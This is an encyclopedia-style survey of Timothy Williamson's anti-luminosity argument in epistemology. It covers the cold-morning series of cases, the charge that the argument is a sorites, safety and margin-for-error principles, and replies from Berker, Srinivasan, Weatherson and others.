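# Anti-luminosity and margin-for-error limits on self-knowledge

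## What it means for a state to be luminous

Philosophers call a state luminous if anyone who is in it can always come to know that they are in it. The usual example is pain. Most people would agree that someone in pain only has to attend to how they feel to know it, whereas someone with high blood pressure may have no idea. Timothy Williamson, who gave the word "luminous" this meaning, argued that pain and nearly all other states are not luminous. He reasoned that because states come and go gradually and knowledge needs some margin for error, a person can be in such a state at a moment when they cannot know it.

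A toothache that fades over an afternoon might clearly hurt at two o'clock and clearly not hurt by six. At some point in between, the person feels only a dull pressure and, even with their full attention on it, is no longer sure that it is pain. One reaction is that if they can't tell that it hurts, it doesn't hurt, because there is nothing more to pain than how it feels to the person who has it. Another is that it may well still hurt a little, and that they lost the ability to know this slightly before they lost the pain. The example alone doesn't favour either reaction, and getting further requires an exact definition of "can always know".

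### Cases, conditions and knowledge

Williamson first published his argument in *Cognitive homelessness* (1996). Its best-known version is the fourth chapter of his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), whose vocabulary has become standard.

A *case* is a possible situation with a designated subject and time. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, quotes the original wording, "a possible total state of a system", where the system is an agent at a time together with their environment. A woman shivering at a bus stop at dawn is one case. The same woman a millisecond later is another, and so is a woman who feels exactly as she does but whose bus stop is a film set. A *condition* either obtains or fails to obtain in each case. Williamson specifies conditions by clauses such as "that one feels cold", in which "one" stands for the subject of the case and the present tense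 for its time. So the condition that one feels cold can obtain in the dawn case and fail in a case at noon.

In this debate, as in most of philosophy, knowledge entails truth, so nobody can know that it is raining when it is dry, however good their reasons for thinking so. Knowledge also requires more than true belief. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker describes someone who decides, purely out of pessimism, that their lottery ticket will lose. The ticket does lose, but they did not know that it would.

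Belief comes in two forms. *Outright belief* is all or nothing, so a person either believes that the shop is open or does not. A *credence* is a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1. Writers on luminosity usually use *degree of confidence* to mean how ready a person is to rely on a proposition as a premise in deciding what to do. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and one winner has a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose. Their confidence in this sense is still low, because they are not prepared to treat the matter as settled and throw the ticket away before the draw. Williamson's argument has one version for outright belief and another for degrees of confidence, and critics treat the two separately.

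The remaining phrase is *in a position to know*. A person can be in a position to know something that they do not yet know. Duncan, in *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, describes someone who is too distracted to notice a pain but would know about it if they paid attention. In the 1996 paper, Williamson added that the person must not only be able to know it but also face no obstacle to knowing it. He also held that if someone is in a position to know that p, and has done what they are in a position to do to decide whether p, then they know that p. To decide whether one is in pain or cold, there is little to do except pay attention.

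In *Epistemic cans*, Kearl and Willard-Kyle deny that "in a position to know" has one fixed meaning. They take it to mean "can know", and what a person can know depends on which facts one holds fixed. Albert, sitting in a windowless study while it rains, can't know that it is raining if one holds fixed that he stays there, but he can if one lets him walk to the front door. They even allow that a person may be in a position to know something false. In their example, a machine reads Sam's mind and ten seconds later displays a 1 if Sam believes that it will, and a 0 otherwise. Sam, who knows how the machine works, can know that it will display a 1 and can know that it will display a 0, though only one of these will turn out true.

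The debate over luminosity needs a stricter reading, on which a person works only with the evidence they already have. On a loose enough reading even high blood pressure would come close to being luminous, since people who have it can usually go and get it measured. The puzzle about falsehoods does no harm here either, because the definition of luminosity concerns only cases in which the condition does obtain:

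A condition C is luminous if and only if, in every case where C obtains, the subject of that case is in a position to know that C obtains.

The word "every" makes luminosity a very strong property. It covers merely possible cases as well as actual ones, so a condition is not luminous if there is even one case in which it obtains and the subject is not in a position to know that it does. A condition that people could recognise 999 times in 1,000 would not be luminous. Counterexamples that depend on the subject's limitations are not the interesting ones. A newborn in pain presumably lacks the concept of pain and so cannot know that it is in pain, but hardly anyone would give up the ordinary view for that reason. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013) presents Williamson's claim as one about normal human beings: someone can introspect as hard as possible and still not come to know that the condition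 obtains.

### Infallibility, certainty and knowing that one knows

Several other ideas about self-knowledge sit close to luminosity, and it is possible to hold one while rejecting another.

A person is *infallible* about a condition if they cannot be wrong in believing that it obtains. A condition is luminous for them if, whenever it obtains, they can know that it does. A very cautious patient might believe they are in pain only when the pain is severe. This patient is never wrong, but if no amount of attention would lead them to believe they are in pain when it is milder, pain is not luminous for them. Another patient might always be able to recognise pain when it is there, but be so afraid of the dentist that they also mistake the vibration of the drill for pain. This patient is fallible, but pain can still be luminous for them, because luminosity concerns only the moments when they are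 in pain.

Attitudes such as trust and resentment may well lack both guarantees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her. Kate has a false belief about her own attitude and fails to recognise the attitude she has. The encyclopedia uses her case against infallibility and against what it calls omniscience, the thesis that being in a mental state suffices for knowing that one is in it. Omniscience is stronger than luminosity, because a distracted person who has not noticed a pain is a counterexample only to omniscience. Kate is a counterexample to luminosity only if honest reflection would not have corrected her belief, which is plausible enough while she still trusts the therapist.

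*Certainty* differs from luminosity in another way. Someone who has just hit their thumb with a hammer may be as certain that they are in pain as anyone can be of anything. But that is only one case, and there could still be fainter pains that nobody could know about. Luminosity also requires knowledge but not certainty. People ordinarily take themselves to know where they parked the car, though they could not rule out every far-fetched way it might have moved since. If knowledge of one's pains were like that, pain could be luminous without anyone being certain of it.

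The *KK principle* is the thesis that whoever knows something also knows, or is in a position to know, that they know it. The "in a position" version is itself a luminosity claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, if KK holds, then knowledge is a luminous state. Consider a pupil who learned the date of a battle years ago and gives it correctly in an examination, but is convinced that they are guessing. Many would say that the pupil knows the date but is in no position to know that they know it. If so, KK is false, but pain could still be luminous, even if people who know that they are in pain cannot always know that they know it. KK could also be true while some pains went unknown, because KK applies only to what people know.

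In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) recalls arguing against KK in "Inexact Knowledge" (1992), an article about the limits of people's ability to tell quantities apart by looking. He noticed only later that the argument extended to a very wide range of conditions, which led to "Cognitive Homelessness". He also points to a predecessor at Oxford, John Cook Wilson, who thought that the consciousness of knowing had to be contained in the knowing itself.

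Smithies, in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, describes a stronger property than luminosity. He calls a condition *transparent* if one is always in a position to know whether it obtains. A transparent condition is luminous, and so is its absence. Sceptical scenarios illustrate how a condition could be luminous without being transparent. Suppose that whoever sees their own hands is in a position to know that they see them. Seeing one's hands would then be luminous, but it would not be transparent, because someone with no hands who has a perfect hallucination of hands cannot know that they are not seeing any.

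### The candidates, and why philosophers wanted them

Most conditions are plainly not luminous. Berker notes that someone blind and paralysed may have hands without being in a position to know it, and Duncan adds that nobody can tell by reflection that they have more than 150,000 hairs on their head. Duncan thinks even wanting revenge is not luminous, since people deceive themselves about such things.

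Berker lists conditions that it is natural to think are luminous: that one is in pain, that one feels cold, that things appear to one a certain way, that one believes something, that two words mean the same in one's own usage, that one's evidence includes a given proposition or at least appears to, and that it is rational for one to believe or do a certain thing. Jenkins would add *judging* and *deliberating*, which are things that happen rather than states one is in. He finds it hard to see how someone could consciously work out the quickest way home without knowing that they were doing so. Williamson concentrated on feeling cold, which he thought had about as good a chance as any of being luminous.

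Philosophers usually trace the idea to Descartes. In "Cognitive Homelessness", Williamson described a constant temptation to postulate a "cognitive home", a realm in which nothing is hidden from us. He said that Descartes took one's own mind to be such a realm, and that Wittgenstein enlarged it to include everything of interest to philosophy. Gilbert Ryle, who rejected this picture, compared it in 1949 to phosphorescent sea water, which is visible by its own light. Descartes wrote more guardedly about sensations than this reputation suggests. In a passage from 1644 quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he allowed that people can perceive their sensations clearly if they take great care to judge no more than the perception contains, but he called this "a very difficult rule to observe". This is advice on avoiding false judgements, so it bears on infallibility, but it does not imply that every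 sensation can be known.

A clearer example is the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who in Berker's view comes closest to openly resting a theory of knowledge on luminosity claims. He was responding to a problem about justification. People support one belief with another, and unless the chain goes on forever or runs in a circle, it has to stop at something that needs no further support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, he held that propositions about how things appear to one are, under certain conditions, "self-presenting" and certain, and that empirical knowledge rests on them. Someone who doubts that there is a tomato on the table can fall back on the proposition that they seem to see something red. This helps much less if they might be unable to know even how things seem to them. The idea still has defenders. In *Luminous enough for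 a cognitive home*, Fumerton (2009) replied to Williamson that a person's inner life is a special sort of cognitive home, importantly different from the rest of what they think they know.

Philosophers have also wanted *evidence* to be luminous, because it seems that people must be able to tell what their evidence is if they are to fit their beliefs to it. Smithies shows how this demand extends to mental states. If a person's mental states determine what evidence they have, and they can always know what evidence they have, then they must also be able to know which of the relevant mental states they are in. Seeing that it is raining looks like a poor candidate for such a state, since people can't always tell it from merely seeming to see rain. Seeming to see rain looks like a better one, which is one reason so many epistemologists have wanted evidence to consist of appearances.

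With rationality, the appeal of luminosity has more to do with fairness. A person may fail to *know* something through bad luck, because of facts outside their view, but irrationality seems to be a different kind of failing. Berker observes that being rational seems to mean doing the best one can with what one has, and that it is strange to call someone irrational when no amount of reflection would have let them discover it. Philosophers who take this view, usually called internalists, want rational people always to be in a position to know whether they are complying with the norms of rationality. They don't require the same for promises. A man who fails to meet a friend as promised because he has the wrong day in mind has still broken his promise, even though he couldn't tell.

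### Conditions that always or never hold

Williamson limits his claim against luminosity by setting aside, as trivial, conditions that obtain in every case or in none. An impossible condition, such as that one is taller than oneself, is luminous by default because it never obtains, and so never obtains unknown to the subject. The condition that one exists, which Berker mentions, obtains in every case because every case has a subject. A subject who considers whether they exist is in a position to know that they do.

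Jenkins and Srinivasan both note that even a condition that always obtains counts as luminous only when it is suitably presented. Anyone who considers the claim that it is either raining or not raining can know that it is true. A theorem of logic three pages long also holds in every case, but someone who meets it in that form may have no way of telling that it is true.

The "eternal" conditions that Srinivasan mentions, which always obtain if they ever do, form an intermediate group. Having been born on a Tuesday is nearly an example, because nobody gradually stops meeting that condition. Williamson's main argument relies on gradual change, so it doesn't apply here, though he sketches other grounds for thinking that eternal conditions aren't luminous either. He called whatever luminous conditions remain "curiosities". Pain and cold are not among them, since a person can stop being in pain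 or feeling cold by steps too small to notice.

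## The argument from gradual change

Williamson built his argument on the example of a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. The example resembles the fading toothache but has enough detail for him to derive a contradiction from it.

Case 0 is the woman's situation at dawn, case 1 is her situation a millisecond later, and so on up to case *n* at noon, where *n* is 21.6 million if dawn is at six o'clock. She warms so slowly that she notices no change from one case to the next, and her confidence that she feels cold also falls gradually. Because she is doing all she can to work out whether she feels cold, she knows that she does whenever she is in a position to know it.

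Srinivasan sets out the argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

- Luminosity: in every case, if the woman feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: in every case before noon, if she knows that she feels cold, she still feels cold in the next case.
- Dawn: she feels cold in case 0.
- Noon: she does not feel cold in case *n*.

She feels cold at dawn, and the luminosity claim implies that she knows it. The margin claim then implies that she still feels cold in case 1. The luminosity claim implies that she knows in case 1 that she feels cold, so the margin claim implies that she feels cold in case 2. After 21.6 million rounds of these two steps, it follows that she feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot.

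The claims about dawn and noon are stipulated in the example, so either the luminosity claim or the margin claim must be rejected. Williamson keeps the margin claim because he thinks, roughly, that a belief is not knowledge if the person could easily have held it when it was false. Most of his critics prefer to keep luminosity.

One might object that nobody can decide anything in a millisecond. Berker answers that the cases can be further apart, as long as there are just as many of them. He would also have the woman's feeling change in tiny steps and stay constant in between, so that she always has a steady feeling to judge. At ten seconds per case, she would take nearly seven years to warm up. A simpler repair is to use fewer cases. If she warms up over a six-hour morning, the change in ten seconds is probably still too small to notice, and the same reasoning works with 2,160 steps.

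### A version with eleven cases

Suppose there are eleven cases, numbered 0 to 10, and the woman feels cold only in cases 0 to 5. If she knew in case 5 that she felt cold, then by the margin claim she would also feel cold in case 6. She doesn't, so in case 5 she feels cold without knowing it, although she is attending to her feelings as hard as she can. Luminosity has to hold in every case, so this one refutes it.

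In cases 0 to 4, however, the margin claim allows her to know that she feels cold, because she still feels cold in the next case. It doesn't guarantee that she knows, since it states only a necessary condition for knowledge. But the argument casts no doubt on the ordinary view that a woman who is freezing at dawn knows that she feels cold.

The failure therefore occurs at the boundary, in what Srinivasan calls a liminal case. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, likewise observes that the argument's counterexamples are always borderline. The original version of the argument establishes only one millisecond of unrecognised cold in a whole morning. The real stretch is presumably longer, because a person's feelings a full second later are also very similar, but it would still be a small part of the morning. Williamson wrote that much is in fact accessible to our knowledge, although almost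 nothing is "inherently accessible to it", and he did not suggest that people are generally ignorant of how they feel.

The same reasoning applies from the warm side. The woman does not feel cold in cases 6 to 10, and the similarity between cases 5 and 6 is symmetric. If knowledge needs a margin in both directions, she cannot know in case 6 that she does not feel cold. So she cannot know whether she feels cold in case 5, where she does, or in case 6, where she does not.

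She also cannot know that she is in case 5 while she is in it. To know "I feel cold but I don't know that I do", she would have to know that she feels cold, and then the second half would be false. The fact that nobody has ever reported such a moment while it was happening is therefore not evidence against Williamson, because people could not knowledgeably report one even if such moments were common.

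### Pain, appearances, meaning and rationality

The argument also applies to conditions other than feeling cold. Weatherson restates it without the clock, using a series of cases, each very similar to its neighbours, that begins where a condition clearly holds and ends where it clearly does not. Berker adds that whatever the condition depends on must change too gradually for the subject to detect the difference between one case and the next, but the condition itself may stop abruptly. In the eleven-case version, the woman's warmth might rise by the same small amount at every step, even though she feels cold in case 5 and not in case 6.

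Berker describes how to build such a series for other conditions. For pain, the person starts in agony, which subsides until they feel nothing. For the condition that there appears to be a computer in front of them, the person sees one clearly at first, and then their eyesight slowly blurs.

Two words can also stop meaning the same thing, though this takes longer. Williamson imagined a difference in tone between two synonyms growing into a difference in what they apply to. A man might at first use "sofa" and "couch" interchangeably. Over the years "sofa" starts to sound a little grander to him, and eventually he will not call the battered couch in his garage a sofa. At some point the words stopped meaning the same for him. If the argument is sound, there was a time just before that when they still meant the same and he was not in a position to know it.

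A belief can also stop being rational gradually. Suppose a woman is waiting in a restaurant for a friend who promised to come at seven. At five past seven, it is rational for her to believe that he is coming. By eleven, it no longer is. Her evidence that he is coming weakens gradually, and no single second seems to make a difference. The margin claim for this condition implies that there is a moment when her belief is still rational but she is not in a position to know that it is.

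Someone might respond by defining a more subjective kind of rationality, one that depends only on how things seem to the person. Berker points out that Williamson's argument would still apply, because this kind of rationality can also go from present to absent through a series of small changes.

### Judging and deliberating

Jenkins grants, for the sake of argument, that no significant mental state is luminous. He objects that Williamson drew a conclusion about all conditions, including those about events such as judging and processes such as deliberating. The stream of consciousness consists of such events and processes, so in his view they are among the best candidates for luminosity.

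Jenkins's case for judging begins with the difference between judging and similar acts. A person can accept that the bus takes an hour by judging it to be true, or by merely supposing it to see what follows. Jenkins suggests that what the person takes themselves to be doing determines which it is, so they are judging only if they take themselves to be judging. This may seem to start a regress, in which every judgement requires a further judgement that one is judging. He replies that people often come to know things without consciously judging them to be true.

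On this view, judging does not end gradually, as feeling cold does in the example of the cold morning. Someone who has just judged that the bus takes an hour is in a noticeably different situation a moment later, when the judgement is over. Jenkins compares judging to seeing a flash of light. Nobody thinks that a person can know they are seeing a flash only if they are still seeing it a moment later, and he finds the same requirement for judging no more plausible.

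He then tries to rebuild the argument with a different series, in which someone judges the same thing over and over and slides by small steps into merely saying the words to themselves. If they could still take themselves to be judging after they had stopped, their earlier belief that they were judging would look unreliable. Jenkins thinks this mistake is impossible. If something feels to a person just like judging, and they take it to be judging, he sees no grounds for denying that it is.

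The absence of a belief would not be such a ground, because people can judge something without coming to believe it. He takes an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a woman sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions make it clear that she doesn't believe it.

This reply relies heavily on the idea that taking oneself to be judging makes it so. Other critics of Williamson have proposed a similar link between feeling cold and believing that one feels cold, so the distinction between states and events may matter less than Jenkins suggests. His case is weaker for deliberation, which he sets aside when answering the rebuilt argument. A reviewer pointed out that people say things like "I stared at the map for five minutes before I remembered that I was trying to find the quickest way home." Someone planning a route in bed can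 also drift into a daydream, or into sleep, without noticing when the planning stopped. Judging is the better candidate for an exception, since it is hard to see how someone could drift out of a single judgement.

### Is it a sorites paradox?

The step-by-step derivation resembles the sorites paradox. If a thousand grains of sand make a heap, then surely 999 do as well, because one grain can't make the difference. Repeating this reasoning enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. If Williamson's argument is of the same kind, it is a poor reason for giving up luminosity.

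Wong (2008) made this charge in *What Williamson's anti-luminosity argument really is*. According to Puczyłowski (2014), in *A Remark on Luminosity*, Wong noticed that the margin claim follows from two simpler ones: whatever a person knows is true, and a person who feels cold at one moment still feels cold a millisecond later. The second claim is a sorites premise, and it implies that the woman still feels cold at noon even if we don't assume luminosity. Wong concluded that Williamson had merely presented a paradox, which does not oblige anyone to reject luminosity.

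Srinivasan replies that Wong's derivation is not the only way to support the margin claim, and that Williamson supports it differently. A false statement can imply a true one. For example, "All birds can fly" is false, but it implies that sparrows can fly, which is true for other reasons. Williamson bases the margin claim on what knowledge requires, which Wong's derivation leaves out.

Williamson himself pointed to a difference in logical form, as Weatherson explains. It is easiest to see with two sentences side by side:

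- If she feels cold now, she feels cold a moment later.
- If she *knows* that she feels cold now, she feels cold a moment later.

The sentence without "knows" forms a chain by itself, because the conclusion of each step is the premise of the next. In the eleven-case version it leads from case 0 to case 10, so it must be false somewhere, and it is false in case 5. The sentence with "knows" forms a chain only with the luminosity claim, because the first step concludes that she feels cold in case 1, while the second requires that she *know* this. Without luminosity, the sentence can be true in all eleven cases, provided that she doesn't know in case 5 that she feels cold.

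Williamson's premise uses "knows" only in its first half, and this matters. Schwarz, in *Luminosity and Infallibility*, contrasts it with the claim that if she knows that she feels cold now, she still *knows* it a moment later. That claim would again be a sorites premise, since it would carry her knowledge through to noon. Weatherson cautions that avoiding the paradox is not by itself a reason to believe the margin claim.

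### Giving "feels cold" a sharp cut-off

Another way to test the charge is to remove the vagueness. If everyone agreed that a heap needs at least 100 grains, the sorites paradox would disappear, because taking one grain from a heap of exactly 100 would plainly leave no heap. Srinivasan gives a feeling a precise threshold in the same way. Suppose that a woman is in a certain condition if and only if her experience of cold measures at least 100 units, and that it now measures exactly 100. The condition has a sharp boundary. But if she would still be disposed to believe that she was in the condition when her experience measured very slightly less than 100 units, the reason for denying that she knows she is in it now is as good as before.

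Schwarz agrees, with one reservation, that Williamson's argument still works however one sharpens "feels cold". The argument assumes that the woman continues to believe she feels cold after she has stopped feeling cold. If every sharpening of "feels cold" came with a matching sharpening of "believes that she feels cold", the belief and the feeling could end at the same time.

Puczyłowski thinks that a sharp cut-off helps Williamson's critics. He imagines someone watching a tall candle burn down. An argument like Williamson's would imply that the candle can be tall without the observer being able to know it, which Puczyłowski attributes to the vagueness of "tall". So he introduces a precise word, "tall*", for a candle that is longer than half its original length. An observer with accurate enough instruments could know that the candle was tall* right up to the last moment, and could know a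 millisecond later that it no longer was. He concludes that the margin claim must be rejected for "tall*".

Puczyłowski is right about an observer with such instruments. But a 20-centimetre candle that burns down evenly in five hours loses about 11 nanometres in a millisecond, far less than anyone can see. Someone watching it with the naked eye cannot tell the last tall* moment from the next, even though "tall*" is precise. The two observers differ in how finely they can measure, so the margin claim's plausibility does not come from vagueness. Puczyłowski is also less confident about mental conditions. When he defines believing something as giving it a probability above 0.5, he admits that he has no conclusive argument against the margin claim.

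Two of the main theories of vagueness imply that even an ordinary, vague feeling of cold has a last moment. Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. Supervaluationists hold that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Nolan (2018) explains in *Lewis on Williamson* that supervaluationists must also say that some number of grains does not make a heap although one more grain would, though they won't identify any particular number as the one. By the same reasoning, they should accept that the woman has a last cold moment, because she has one wherever the boundary falls.

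This affects how strong the margin claim has to be. Nolan discusses a 1999 letter in which the philosopher David Lewis told Williamson that speakers may assert what is true on *nearly* every way of making their words precise. By that standard, someone could deny of each number that it marks the edge of a heap, while insisting that some number does. Each statement is acceptable, but they cannot all be true. If the margin claim were acceptable only in this relaxed sense, it could not support a chain of 21.6 million steps, because the small exceptions might add up. Williamson needs it to hold wherever one draws the line, including at the step where the cold ends.

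Part of Wong's suspicion still stands. Berker reports that many people find the margin claim obvious when they first hear it. But people also find it obvious that one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not. Berker concludes that intuitions about applying vague words to nearly identical cases deserve little trust, and that the margin claim needs independent support.

The sorites can return at that point too. Larrauri Pertierra (2024), in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, warns that some defences of the margin claim assume that if the woman believes in one case that she feels cold, she also believes it in the next. This premise does form a chain by itself, and it would follow that at noon she still believes she feels cold, when in fact she feels hot.

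## How safety leads to a margin for error

A traveller glances at a station clock at exactly three in the afternoon and correctly believes that it is three, but the clock stopped at three o'clock last week. Hardly anyone would say that the traveller knows the time, because a minute later the traveller would have formed the same belief and been wrong. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, an account of a talk by the philosopher John Hawthorne, contrasts this with reading a working clock. Someone reading a working clock a minute later would have read a different time and still been right.

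Philosophers call a belief *safe* if it could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as the foremost defenders of the view that knowledge requires safety. Williamson uses this requirement to support the margin claim that the woman on the cold morning knows that she feels cold only if she still feels cold in the next case. Whether the requirement supports it depends on what "could not easily have been false" means.

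### Versions of safety

Three versions matter most for the argument:

- Ordinary safety: someone knows that p only if p is true in every sufficiently similar case in which they believe that p.
- Basis-relative safety: someone knows that p on a certain basis only if p is true in every sufficiently similar case in which they believe that p on a sufficiently similar basis.
- Strong safety: someone knows that p only if p is true in every sufficiently similar case, whether or not they believe it there.

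Ordinary safety explains what is wrong with the stopped clock, but it is too strict in other situations, so most of its defenders take the basis of the belief into account. Suppose a woman can see that her colleague is sitting down. In a similar case, he is standing in another room and a liar tells her he is sitting. Her belief in that case is false, but this seems irrelevant to whether she knows he is sitting when she can see him.

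Strong safety directly implies the margin claim. In the eleven-case version of the cold morning, the woman feels cold in case 5 but not in the very similar case 6, so strong safety implies that she does not know in case 5 that she feels cold. Weatherson argues that no other version of safety justifies the margin claim directly.

But strong safety would also rule out a great deal of ordinary knowledge. Berker imagines looking at a green leaf on a nearby tree. The leaf could easily have been brown or have fallen already, so in some very similar cases one is not seeing a green leaf. Strong safety therefore implies that nobody looking at the leaf knows that they are seeing a green leaf, which is absurd. A defender of strong safety could exclude those cases as not similar enough, but would then have to exclude the cases in which a losing lottery ticket wins, since those require the balls to bounce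 differently, which is a bigger change than the colour of one leaf. Strong safety could then no longer explain why a pessimist doesn't know that their ticket will lose. If the leaf cases are instead excluded because the onlooker would have different beliefs in them, strong safety becomes the same as ordinary safety.

Weatherson objects to strong safety with an example from arithmetic. A man who guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438 does not know it, but the sum is 438 in every case, so his guess passes the tests of both strong and ordinary safety. Weatherson suggests asking instead whether the same belief, considered as a state of the man's brain, could easily have had a false content, such as that the sum is 338. Another proposal, which he takes from Mark Sainsbury, is to ask whether the mechanism that produced the belief produces true beliefs in all similar cases.

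Williamson mentions in passing a version of safety that handles lucky sums by also counting false beliefs in *similar* propositions. Berker points out that this version helps even less with the cold morning case. As the woman warms up, she stops believing that she feels cold and starts believing that she feels "coldish". A chain of reasoning that allows such shifts leads to the conclusion that she feels hot at noon, which is true.

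### When the belief stops

Ordinary safety is far more plausible than strong safety, but it does not imply the margin claim, because it concerns only those similar cases in which the person still has the belief. Suppose that the woman feels cold in cases 0 to 5 only, and believes that she feels cold in exactly those cases. Case 6 is very similar to case 5, but in case 6 she neither feels cold nor believes that she does, so it does not make her belief in case 5 unsafe. So nothing in the series rules out her knowing in case 5 that she feels cold.

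According to Schwarz's *Luminosity Everywhere* (2006), the gap arises because safety excludes false beliefs from the cases surrounding a case of knowledge but doesn't require true beliefs in them, since they might contain no such belief at all. Schwarz thinks this defeats Williamson's argument whatever condition it is applied to, even the condition that it is raining, which other reasons clearly show is not luminous.

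Luminosity survives only if the woman stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, after case 5. If she stopped believing it after case 4, she would feel cold in case 5 without believing it, and so without knowing it. If she still believed it in case 6, she would be wrong there, and her belief in case 5 would be unsafe. Berker asks how Williamson can rule out that her belief and her feeling end together. Adding the basis of the belief to the safety condition does not help Williamson, because if she has no belief in case 6, she has no belief on a similar basis there either.

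The obvious way to get from safety to a margin for error is to assume that if the woman believes in one case that she feels cold, she also believes it in the next. Together with ordinary safety, this implies the margin claim, but it is the sorites premise that Larrauri Pertierra warned against. Berker also considers the weaker premise that if she *knows* in one case that she feels cold, she at least *believes* it in the next. This premise can't by itself be applied repeatedly from case to case, but he sees no reason to accept it except that Williamson needs it. Someone can know something and, in a very similar case, suspend judgement about it or irrationally deny it.

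A commenter on Schwarz's essay replied that Williamson describes the morning so that the woman's confidence falls only slightly at each step, which seems to rule out a sudden switch. Williamson's full defence of the margin claim relies on a version of safety for degrees of confidence, but it is possible to close the gap without one.

### Srinivasan's argument from dispositions

Srinivasan closes the gap by considering what could have happened as well as what did. Suppose it is raining, and a man believes so because he looks towards his window, where a prankster has put up a screen showing rain. He doesn't know that it is raining, because the rain could have just stopped and he would still have believed it was falling. This is so even if the rain continues all day and he is never wrong. Likewise, the woman's belief in case 5 can be unsafe because of a mistake she never actually makes.

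One premise of her argument is that people who believe something about themselves in one situation have at least some disposition to believe it in any very similar situation. She illustrates this with a jar of 1,000 marbles. Someone who looks at it and believes that it contains a lot of marbles would be disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999, seen from the same distance and in the same light, even if for some reason they did not form the belief about the second jar.

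In case 5 of the eleven, the woman believes that she feels cold. Case 6 is very similar, so in case 6 she is disposed to believe that she feels cold, whether or not she does believe it. There is therefore a possible case, 6*, in which her sensations are exactly as they are in case 6 and she believes that she feels cold. She does not feel cold in case 6, so she does not feel cold in case 6* either, and her belief in case 6* is false. If case 6* is similar enough to case 5, ordinary safety implies that she does not know in case 5 that she feels cold.

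The argument works even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the moment she stops feeling cold. It also avoids the sorites premise, because it requires only a possible belief in case 6*, and she may have no such belief in case 6 itself. A defender of luminosity who accepts ordinary safety can resist the argument only by saying that, in the first case where the woman no longer feels cold, she isn't even disposed to believe that she does. Srinivasan finds this implausible for creatures like us, assuming at this stage that feeling cold does not partly consist in believing that one feels cold.

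Williamson appealed to people's limited powers of discrimination. Srinivasan prefers to rely on dispositions, partly because a defender of luminosity could deny that people have limited powers to discriminate among their own feelings. Discriminating between two things is also different from classifying them. Someone may be able to hear that French and German are different languages without knowing which is French.

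Berker had already considered a premise like the one about case 6*, and he objected that applying it repeatedly leads to an incredible result. If for every possible case in which the woman believes that she feels cold there is a slightly warmer one in which she still believes it, there must be a possible case in which she feels as if she were at the centre of the sun and believes that she feels cold. Berker doubts that any being could have beliefs and experiences so badly mismatched.

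Srinivasan answers that such a case is possible but harmless. Many small differences can add up to a large one, so a case at the end of a long chain need not resemble anything on the cold morning. The person in it might have undergone prolonged psychological priming, or might distrust every inclination to judge how they feel because of a philosophical theory. The bare possibility of such a person threatens ordinary knowledge of one's feelings no more than the bare possibility of being deceived by a demon does. She adds that repeating the premise about the actual morning does not yield Berker's result, which also requires similar premises about the merely possible cases. Her answer seems right unless feelings and beliefs about them are linked in a way that rules out such a person, and Berker's doubts are strongest if they are.

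Her reply draws attention to a weak point in her argument. Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti-Luminosity-Argument*, objects that she implicitly treats similarity as transitive, meaning that if one case is similar to a second and the second to a third, the first is similar to the third. Case 5 is similar to case 6, and the woman's disposition in case 6 shows, at best, that case 6* is similar to case 6. But ordinary safety requires case 6* to be similar to case 5, which does not follow.

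As Larrauri Pertierra explains, Vanrie argues that the sorites returns if we add a rule that any case similar to case 6 is also similar to case 6*, since the woman's sensations are the same in both. Case 7 is similar to case 6, so by this rule it is similar to case 6*, where the woman believes that she feels cold. By the premise about dispositions, she is then disposed to believe it in case 7 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each later case until noon. Larrauri Pertierra tries to repair the argument with a narrower rule, on which a disposition that has led to belief in one case carries the belief over only to cases that have the same relevant content and are sufficiently similar. This avoids the sorites, but it supports the margin claim only where the possible case is similar enough to the actual one.

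That may be enough, because the margin claim is disputed only at the step from case 5 to case 6. Srinivasan therefore needs case 6* to be close to case 5, and she can allow the disposition to disappear long before noon. When neighbouring cases are a millisecond apart, it would be odd if case 6* were close to case 6 but too far from case 5 to matter.

It is harder to say whether case 6* is close to case 6. Srinivasan mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length appear unequal. People who know about the illusion may remain disposed to believe that the lines are unequal, but they suppress the disposition so well that they come nowhere near believing it. Srinivasan considers such cases unusual. If the woman's disposition in case 6 were like that, her belief in case 5 could be safe, but nothing in the description of the morning suggests that she is suppressing anything.

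### Does knowledge have to be safe?

Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. Rohrbaugh and Neta (2004), in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge*, argue that the requirement has two readings, one obviously true but no use to Williamson and the other false. In one of their examples, a person drinks a glass of pure water next to someone who has just won a lottery. Had she lost, she would have secretly added a tasteless poison to the water. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, although they could easily have had the same belief about poisoned water. Comesaña (2005), in *Unsafe knowledge*, also offers a counterexample to safety, aimed mainly at Sosa's definition.

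Bogardus, in *Knowledge Under Threat*, rejects both attempts. He thinks that a danger just before someone forms a belief does not show that they formed it unsafely, and the danger has passed by the time the person drinks. He still concludes that knowledge does not require safety, because he believes he has a better counterexample. Berker is unconvinced by the examples of Neta and Rohrbaugh, Comesaña, Brueckner and Fiocco, and Conee. In each pair of cases, he says, either it is far from clear that the person knows in the first case, or it is far from clear that the second is similar enough to count.

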